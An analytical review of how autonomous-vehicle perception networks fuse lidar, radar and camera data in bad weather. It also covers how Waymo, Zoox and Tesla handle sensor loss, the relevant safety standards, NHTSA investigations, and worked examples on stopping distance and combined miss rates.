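This rule reflects how lidar returns thin out with distance, but it does not detect a failure. A lidar with an iced-over window would get the same share at 20 m as a clean one, and only the other parts of the network could compensate. Palladin and colleagues tested the network with and without the rule. For pedestrians 50 to 80 m away, the rule raised AP from 29.5 to 35.6 by day and from 24.0 to 26.9 at night. They did not report this comparison separately for fog and snow.

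In dense or light fog, SAMFusion scored 34.3 for pedestrians at 50 to 80 m, while the best of four camera and lidar detectors scored 17.1. For cars at that distance, the gain was only 0.7 points. SAMFusion also used two sensors that the other detectors lacked, so its lead does not show how much the weighting contributes. The scoring was also lenient, because a pedestrian box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.1 or more, which a box 0.6 m wide still reaches when it is 0.49 m too far to one side.

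### Teaching a network which pixels to trust

Both ASF and SAMFusion learn their weights from the detection loss, which rewards correct boxes but does not directly measure the state of a sensor. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) argue in *RAF* that this loss is not enough. They add a camera to L4DR and 3D-LRF and train a map of how reliable each part of the image is.

They sorted K-Radar's 58 sequences by hand into 21 with a clean camera view, 28 with a partly blocked view and 9 with a completely blocked one. The network compares the lidar and radar features at each point with the image features at the same place. Training pushes the similarity towards 1 in clean images and towards 0 in blocked ones. The similarity scores then serve as labels for the reliability map R, and the network multiplies the camera features by

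0.2 + 0.8R,

so a pixel that it rates as useless keeps a fifth of its strength. Small calibration errors can shift a lidar point onto the wrong pixel, so during training the method looks for the best match in a 5 by 5 window.

| L4DR version (bird's-eye-view AP, IoU 0.5) | Clean view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Camera added without reliability map | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
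| Camera added with reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

A blocked camera lowers the score by 3.4 points when the network has no reliability map, but does not lower it when the network has one. This is one of the clearest tests on recorded weather of how well a network estimates sensor reliability, because people assessed the camera's state separately. However, the test compares whole sequences, so it doesn't show whether the map picks out the right pixels.

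Park and colleagues also trained the same map using only the detection loss. Overall AP fell from 78.6 to 76.4, below the version without any map, and on 3D-LRF the 3D score fell from 39.1 to 33.1. With direct supervision and the search window, L4DR reached 82.0. This casts doubt on weights learned purely from detection, but ASF's results support them. A likely reason is that ASF's loss includes each sensor alone and in pairs, so the network learns what every sensor can do without the others.

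RAF estimates the reliability of the camera only. Park and colleagues leave the reliability of lidar and radar to future work, so their map does not cover a frozen lidar window.

### Choosing sensors instead of weighting them

*HydraFusion* (Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque, 2022) describes a network with seven detectors. Four use one sensor each (two cameras, lidar and radar), and three combine several sensors early. For each frame, a gate selects some of the detectors and merges their boxes. The paper compares several gates on RADIATE, a dataset with snow, fog, rain and night driving. One gate follows fixed rules for seven driving contexts, such as "snow" or "motorway", which it would get from a map or a weather service. Two others learn to predict each detector's error from the sensor features. The "optimal" gate uses the actual error, which would not be available in a moving car.

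With three detectors per frame, HydraFusion reached an mAP of 76.4 with fixed rules, 81.3 with the best learned gate and 81.6 with the optimal gate, which chooses detectors using the right answer. Running all seven detectors with the learned gate's merging method gave only 65.7, so using more sensor data made the result worse. HydraFusion is the only one of these networks that the researchers compared with an optimal gate.

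The optimal gate is not a true upper limit on mAP, so the small gap to it is less impressive than it looks. When each gate could select only one detector, the fixed rules scored 77.6 and the optimal gate 73.0. The lowest training error evidently does not always give the highest mAP, and the gates also used different merging methods.

On RADIATE, radar alone scored 69.4, lidar alone 61.9 and a single camera 65.3. RADIATE is the only dataset here on which radar beats lidar overall. Its radar rotates to scan the full circle, like the Oxford radar, so it gives far denser data than the radar in Seeing Through Fog. The researchers report only averages over all conditions, so it is unclear how much bad weather affected these scores.

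*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) routes each possible object separately to a camera, lidar or fused branch, based on a summary of the whole scene and the features around that object. A distant pedestrian can go to the camera branch while a nearby car in the same frame goes to the lidar branch. During training, the researchers deliberately weakened one sensor and taught the router which branch was then correct.

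In their tests, the router sent most objects to the camera branch after a lidar failure and to the lidar branch after a camera failure. This confirms that it reacts to a failed sensor, but total failures are the easy cases. The paper does not report how often the router chose the right branch for individual objects in fog or snow. The researchers tested the design without the router and scene summary only on clean data, where the complete design scored 71.1 and a single fused branch scored 70.7. Adding the scene summary lowered the score from 70.8 to 69.6 unless they trained it on descriptions of the weather and time of day, much as RAF did worse when its judgement had no training signal of its own.

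### Do simulated and recorded weather agree?

SARFusion's weather scores come from artificially corrupted nuScenes data, and such results can differ greatly from those on real drives. Simulated snow lowered the mAP of the lidar detector CenterPoint only from 59.3 to 55.9. On K-Radar, ASF's lidar-only score for sedans was 18.5 points lower in heavy snow than in normal weather. The two measures differ, but simulated snow that only adds noise to the points leaves out the snow that piles up on the sensor. The loss in real fog can be larger or smaller than in simulated fog. Simulated fog lowered CenterPoint's score by 15 points, while dense fog recorded in northern Europe lowered the lidar-only detector's score by 32 points and K-Radar's fog caused no loss.

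Networks that combine sensor data without checking it can perform worse than a single sensor, both in simulations with blank inputs and in recorded weather. Two studies of recorded weather also found similar benefits from lidar. Park and colleagues added lidar to CRN, a camera and radar detector, and gained 31 points in normal weather but 9 in heavy snow. ASF lost almost the same amounts without lidar, 30 and 9 points, although the two studies scored different areas at different thresholds.

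The ranking of individual methods is much less stable. In the ASF paper's comparison, 3D-LRF beats L4DR in heavy snow by 64.1 to 53.8. When Park and colleagues ran 3D-LRF again, it scored 36.0, well below L4DR. SAMFusion led its rivals on the recordings from northern Europe, but Park and colleagues' version scored 56.7 on K-Radar, against 77.5 for L4DR. They had to rebuild it without the gated camera and radar height, which probably explains part of the gap. They did not include ASF in their comparison.

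### What the recordings leave out

The labels often depend on the sensor under test. In Seeing Through Fog, the labellers marked cars with fewer than five lidar points as "don't care", so those cars do not count in the scores. Radar or a camera would help most with these cars when lidar fails. Palladin and colleagues say this exclusion is why SAMFusion gained so little for cars. They labelled pedestrians more completely, and the gains for pedestrians in fog reached 17 points.

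Paek and Kong note that labellers often use lidar as the reference for other sensors. If snow hides a car from the lidar and the labels miss it too, a radar detector's correct detection of that car counts as a false alarm. Radar's scores in heavy snow could therefore be too low.

K-Radar's 58 sequences cover seven weather types, so there are only a handful for each, and frames from one drive show many of the same vehicles. The gaps are visible in the scores for buses and trucks, which are missing for fog and below 9 in 3D for every combination of sensors in rain. A difference of 2 points between radar and lidar for sedans in heavy snow could easily change with a few more drives.

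All of K-Radar's labels lie in front of the car, so its scores don't measure how well a system detects vehicles overtaking from behind or crossing from the side. The data was recorded only in South Korea, with one set of sensors. Another car might place its lidar where less snow collects, or fit a heater or wiper to the lidar's window, which would change the point at which radar starts to outperform lidar.

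## Deployed vehicles and safety rules: what a lost sensor means on the road

Robotaxis carry heaters and wipers for their sensors. They can also stop driving, which none of the detectors in the experiments could do. Operators describe the heaters and wipers in general terms and give few figures on how often a sensor fails or how well the car detects other vehicles afterwards. Tesla instead relies on cameras alone, and the US regulator is investigating what its software does when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view.

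### How Waymo and Zoox deal with a failing sensor

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave its sixth-generation system 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views all around the car (Waymo, 2024). If one sensor fails, another should still cover the same direction, though it may be a different kind of sensor.

Waymo (2017) described cars that run thousands of checks for faults in their own systems each second and have backups for steering, braking, power and computing. To deal with dirt and ice, Waymo's previous-generation system used water-repellent films, careful shaping of the airflow around the sensors, puffs of air and wipers (Waymo, 2021). For winter driving, the cleaning system also uses heating elements, which let cars stay in service without pulling over, according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025).

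If cleaning fails, the car can continue on its other sensors. Waymo (2026) relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited. In a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov described a car that caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove and used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. This single example does not show how often this works, and it concerns a blocked camera. In most of the earlier experiments, losing the cameras did far less harm than losing the lidar. These accounts do not describe what happens when a car loses its main lidar on a freeway.

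Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, follows similar principles. Zoox (2021) set a goal of having no single point of failure that affects safety, and its cars also have overlapping cameras, lidars and radars. EVMagz calls the design "fail-operational", meaning the vehicle should keep working safely after a component fails. For example, if a battery or power converter stops, the car pulls over, switches on its hazard lights and opens its doors.

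Both companies' backups deal mainly with parts that break, but a car can also lose its view while its sensors still work. In July 2026, Zoox recalled the driving software of up to 105 vehicles. According to the recall notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the software could fail to detect heavy smoke and drive into it, particularly at emergency scenes. The notice does not mention any broken sensor.

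### Reaching a safe stop

A car that can no longer drive normally has to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Level 4 vehicles, such as today's robotaxis, must reach this state without human help. Waymo (2020) described a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Fox News reported in August 2026 that both computers in the newest cars can run the full workload in parallel and either can take over. Remote staff can give the car information, but they do not drive it.

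A vehicle that stops because of a fault can be hit from behind. In February 2024, a Zoox test car turning right in San Francisco braked to reach a minimal risk condition after an "unexpected system fault", and the car behind ran into it, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA also examined 258 Zoox vehicles because their sudden braking had led to rear-end collisions, and closed the case in March 2025, according to its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). Understanding AI's review of Waymo's crashes, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, identifies safe stopping as the company's biggest difficulty.

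UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car that has to stop by itself to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². At that limit, stopping from 100 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 96 m. The car has to detect other vehicles throughout the stop with its remaining sensors. Predicting lidar features from earlier frames would cover only the start, since most of the benefit is gone after about two seconds.

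### Example 1: stopping within the detector's range

A detection range limits how fast a car can safely drive. Suppose a car needs 0.5 seconds to detect a stationary vehicle and start braking, and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed v in metres per second, it travels

0.5v + v²/12

before it stops. Qian and colleagues scored MVDNet only out to 32 m. Setting the distance to 32 m gives v = 16.8 m/s, or about 60 km/h. The car covers 8.4 m before the brakes act and 23.6 m while braking.

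The table repeats the calculation for other ranges from the earlier sections, and for braking at 3 m/s², a plausible value on packed snow.

| Range | Where it comes from | Top speed, 6 m/s² | Top speed, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Lidar in simulated dense fog | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 25 m | Longest lidar range recorded in dense fog | 52 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 32 m | Scored area in the MVDNet tests | 61 km/h | 45 km/h |
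| 72 m | Scored area ahead of the car in ASF's K-Radar tests | 96 km/h | 70 km/h |

Snow therefore lowers the safe speed in two ways, by shortening the lidar's range and by lengthening the braking distance. If two cars drive towards each other at the same speed and both react as in the example, each has only 16 m to stop, and the safe speed falls further, to about 40 km/h.

The 32 m is the edge of the test area. The Oxford radar reaches much farther, so MVDNet may well detect vehicles beyond 32 m, but its scores don't cover that range. The calculation also assumes that the detector finds a vehicle as soon as it comes within 32 m. A detector that usually finds vehicles only at 20 m allows only a lower speed, and a score averaged over all distances doesn't show this difference.

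### Faults and known weaknesses in the safety standards

Carmakers and robotaxi companies use three main standards to argue that a vehicle is safe enough. In the United States they do so voluntarily.

ISO 26262 is an international standard for functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk when electrical or electronic parts malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it, and the rating determines how strict the requirements are. For the highest class, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. A lidar whose laser stops working falls under this standard, and the car has to detect the fault and respond before it can cause a crash.

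A lidar that sees 25 m in fog is working as designed, so its short range is not a fault. ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, either because the designers overlooked a situation or because the equipment is not good enough for it. Developers identify the conditions that trigger the weakness, such as fog, glare or smoke. They then improve the system, limit where and when it may drive, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. The Zoox smoke recall is a clear example of a problem this standard addresses.

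UL 4600, first published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, applies to the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Developers must address a long list of topics, including degraded sensors and causes that could disable several backups at once, but the standard does not prescribe a set of sensors or a minimum detection score.

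Zoox (2026) published a safety case framework in September. It combines several methods of hazard analysis, including one that examines how each part can fail, and adds up the remaining risks. Zoox treats safety as a property of the entire system, including its operations. This approach suits the analysis of a missing sensor, because the effect of the loss depends on the fusion network, the car's speed and where the car can stop.

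### Tesla's choice to drive on cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. The company said that its radar-free Model 3 and Model Y kept or improved their active safety ratings, according to Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. In 2022 the company also dropped the short-range ultrasonic sensors. Its robotaxi service, which started in Austin in 2025, uses only cameras.

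A Tesla is like the single-sensor baseline in the earlier experiments because it relies only on cameras. Its network never learned to depend on lidar, so a lidar failure cannot make it collapse. But when all the cameras facing a given direction lose their view, the car has no other kind of sensor to fall back on.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the choice on safety grounds. Teslarati quoted him as saying that "radar actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. Futurism reported a later post in which Musk asked "which one wins?" when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, and concluded that this ambiguity adds risk. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued in February 2026 that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem". Finviz quoted him as saying that the cameras already provide enough information and the difficulty is extracting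 it.

Musk has not always rejected radar outright. According to Electrek, he already worried about conflicts between sensors in 2021 but accepted that a radar with much higher resolution would be worth using.

### The regulator's inquiry

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. The driver remains responsible while FSD is on, so the system's main task when its cameras cannot see is to detect the problem and warn the driver in time.

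NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that investigators had identified nine crashes by 18 March 2026, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes they reviewed, FSD either did not recognise that glare or dust had impaired its cameras or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In the crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

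In June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, Tesla began updating the system that detects poor visibility. By its own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says that a newer technique, which reads the raw light counts from the camera chip, solves the glare problem. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know which cars had this technique.

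NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and this stage typically precedes a recall. NHTSA (2026) will assess whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond. It could find a defect in these warnings without taking a position on whether a car needs radar in addition to cameras.

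As part of the inquiry, NHTSA demands all material connected with a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July. It also asks how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the first sign of it and then to warn the driver. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m in each second of that delay. Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face fines of up to $27,874 a day, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). The analysis appears to be still open in early December 2026.

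On the day of the letter, NHTSA closed another Tesla investigation, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. The case covered 695,000 cars and concerned unexpected braking, the opposite error, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Waymo's case against camera-only driving

Dolgov made the opposing case in August 2026, in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School, without naming Tesla. Dolgov agreed that people drive with their eyes alone, so cameras are a reasonable choice for an assistance product or for roughly matching a human driver. But Dolgov argued that for a car that must be much safer than a human, weak sensors produce a safety curve that "flattens out way too early". The evidence included a dust storm in Phoenix where the camera showed almost nothing but the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside.

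Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, takes a similar view. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports her saying that rivals who often rely only on cameras quickly reach 90% performance, which is not enough without a driver. Price (2026) reports in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* that the dispute continued in October, when Musk used that phrase while promoting a Tesla update that detects animals at night.

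Electrek supports Waymo's side with crash figures. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 220 million miles without a driver, while Tesla's robotaxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers despite having a safety monitor on board. Tesla's cars had covered only 380,000 miles with no monitor. The gap is large, but it does not show how much the sensors contribute, because the companies also differ in software, experience and where they drive.

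Musk is right that a second sensor can do harm, but the harm comes from bad weighting, and fusion does not have to choose one sensor over the other. In the earlier example of one car measured by lidar and radar, a network that averaged the two readings would have an error of 0.20 m, four times that of the lidar alone. Weighting each reading by its precision avoids this. Similarly, in the dense fog recordings, ordinary fusion did worse than a camera alone, while fusion weighted by the sensors' condition did better.

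Elluswamy's argument, which amounts to saying that lidar and radar detect nothing important that cameras miss, is harder to settle. In ordinary daylight this may be nearly true. In thick dust, the camera image may contain no trace of the car ahead, and better software cannot recover the missing information. A careful human driver would slow down or stop, and a camera-only car could do the same. The case for cameras therefore depends on the car detecting when its cameras cannot see, and NHTSA is questioning that ability.

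### Example 2: vehicles that both sensors miss

Suppose a lidar detector misses 1% of vehicles and a radar detector misses 5%, and the car reacts if either one reports a vehicle. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or 0.05% of vehicles, which is one in 2,000.

If a tenth of the lidar's misses are vehicles that the radar always misses too, for example because a wall hides them, these make up 0.1% of all vehicles. The radar also misses 5% of the other 0.9% that the lidar misses, which adds 0.045%. The total is 0.145%, almost three times the earlier figure.

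A better radar does little to reduce the misses that both sensors share. If the radar's miss rate for the other vehicles falls from 5% to 1%, the combined miss rate falls only from 0.145% to 0.109%. With the 5% radar, losing the lidar raises the miss rate to at least 5%, about 34 times the rate with both sensors. Losing one sensor can therefore be serious even when the pair looks very reliable.

The rule for merging the detectors matters as much as their miss rates, and choosing it is the practical form of Musk's question about which sensor wins. A car that reacts only when both detectors report a vehicle misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or 5.95%, of vehicles if the sensors' misses are independent, which is worse than either sensor alone. Reacting to either report keeps misses low but adds together the false alarms of both sensors, and each false alarm can make the car brake unnecessarily and risk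 a rear-end collision.

### One joint network or separate detectors

The example assumes two separate detectors. A jointly trained network does not provide that redundancy, because lidar and radar data pass through shared layers, and one flaw there can make the car miss a vehicle that both sensors captured clearly.

ISO 26262 distinguishes two ways in which backups can fail together. In a cascading failure, one part's failure makes another fail. The nuScenes tests in which fusion networks found nothing without lidar, although all six cameras worked, fit this description. Dropout training can largely prevent this kind of failure. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several parts at once. Dropout training does not rule this out; for example, the joint network could fail on a rare type of vehicle missing from its training data, whichever sensors are working.

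Separate detectors reduce this risk but do not remove it. Detectors that the same team trains on the same recordings, with labels drawn on the lidar points, may overlook the same unusual vehicles. Heavy snow can also cover both sensors at once.

Late merging has a drawback too, because each detector discards weak evidence before the merging step can use it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a vehicle at some spot, and each sensor independently returns a faint signal that is six times as likely if a vehicle is there than if not. One signal raises the probability to 40%, and both together raise it to 80%. If each detector reports only vehicles above 50%, neither reports a vehicle there, while a joint network could. The merging step can recover some of the lost evidence if the detectors also pass on their less confident boxes.

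Waymo's public description fits a joint design. Dolgov said that each sensor has its own encoder, that the data are then fused into a single view of the world, and that the sensors are "not backups to each other". The second computer does not change this design. If both computers run the same network, the second protects against a broken chip but repeats the network's mistakes.

Zoox seems to combine both approaches. *Zoox Perception Stack*, an unofficial technical summary, describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar features early. Camera and lidar data can arrive up to 0.1 seconds apart, and the design accounts for this delay. *Zoox Non-ML and Hybrid-ML Perception Techniques*, also an unofficial summary, describes a separate, geometry-based collision check. Such a check only has to determine whether something solid is in the car's path, so it can use simpler rules and is less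 likely to share the network's blind spots.

On the evidence so far, the most sensible design is probably a joint network trained on every combination of sensors, with a simpler independent check alongside it. The joint network gives the best detection, and the check catches some of its mistakes. An operator could test this by running single-sensor detectors in the background and counting how often the joint network misses a vehicle that one of them finds. None of the lidar and radar studies in the earlier sections reports such a count.

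### Why average precision is not a failure rate

Detectors with the same AP can make different errors, so a detector with an AP of 90 does not necessarily miss 10% of vehicles. One detector could reach that score by finding 90% of the vehicles, never finding the others and never reporting a false one. Another could reach it by finding every vehicle, with one in ten of its boxes false at every confidence level. A car relying on the second detector would miss no vehicles but would brake for some that do not exist.

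The position thresholds also matter less on the road than in the tests. At an IoU threshold of 0.8, a box 0.3 m too far to one side counts as a miss, but a car would still brake for the vehicle it marks. AP also gives a parked car at the edge of the road the same weight as a car stopped directly ahead.

Average precision (AP) scores detections frame by frame, but a crash usually depends on a series of frames. If a detector misses a vehicle in 10% of frames at random, the chance that it misses the vehicle in five frames in a row is 0.001%. If ice on the lidar's window causes the misses, the detector may miss the same vehicle in every frame, yet AP can be the same in both cases.

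The datasets are far too short to measure a small rate of failures per hour. nuScenes contains about 5.6 hours of driving. Even if a detector made no dangerous mistakes in that time, its true rate could be as high as one every two hours, at 95% confidence. The 100-million-hour target in ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults, not how often a working network fails to detect a car.

### What incident reports reveal

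Under a standing order from NHTSA, companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver-assistance systems. The reports give the date, place, speed and a short account. They can show that a fault made a car stop in traffic, as in the 2024 Zoox case. That report does not identify the part that failed. It mentions damage to a radar, but the collision caused it.

A sensor failure that ends in a safe stop produces no crash report, so the reports cannot show how often lidar or radar fails, how often the car detects the failure, or how often it reaches a minimal risk condition without trouble. NHTSA also found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform analysis of crashes with FSD engaged, which may have led to under-reporting.

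Sensor loss has probably not caused many serious crashes in Waymo's service so far, though the evidence is indirect. Sensors must have become dirty or failed many times in 220 million miles, and the company's low crash rate includes any serious crashes that resulted. But Waymo uses local conditions to decide when its cars operate, so the record may include little driving in the heavy snow and dense fog where the experiments found the largest losses.
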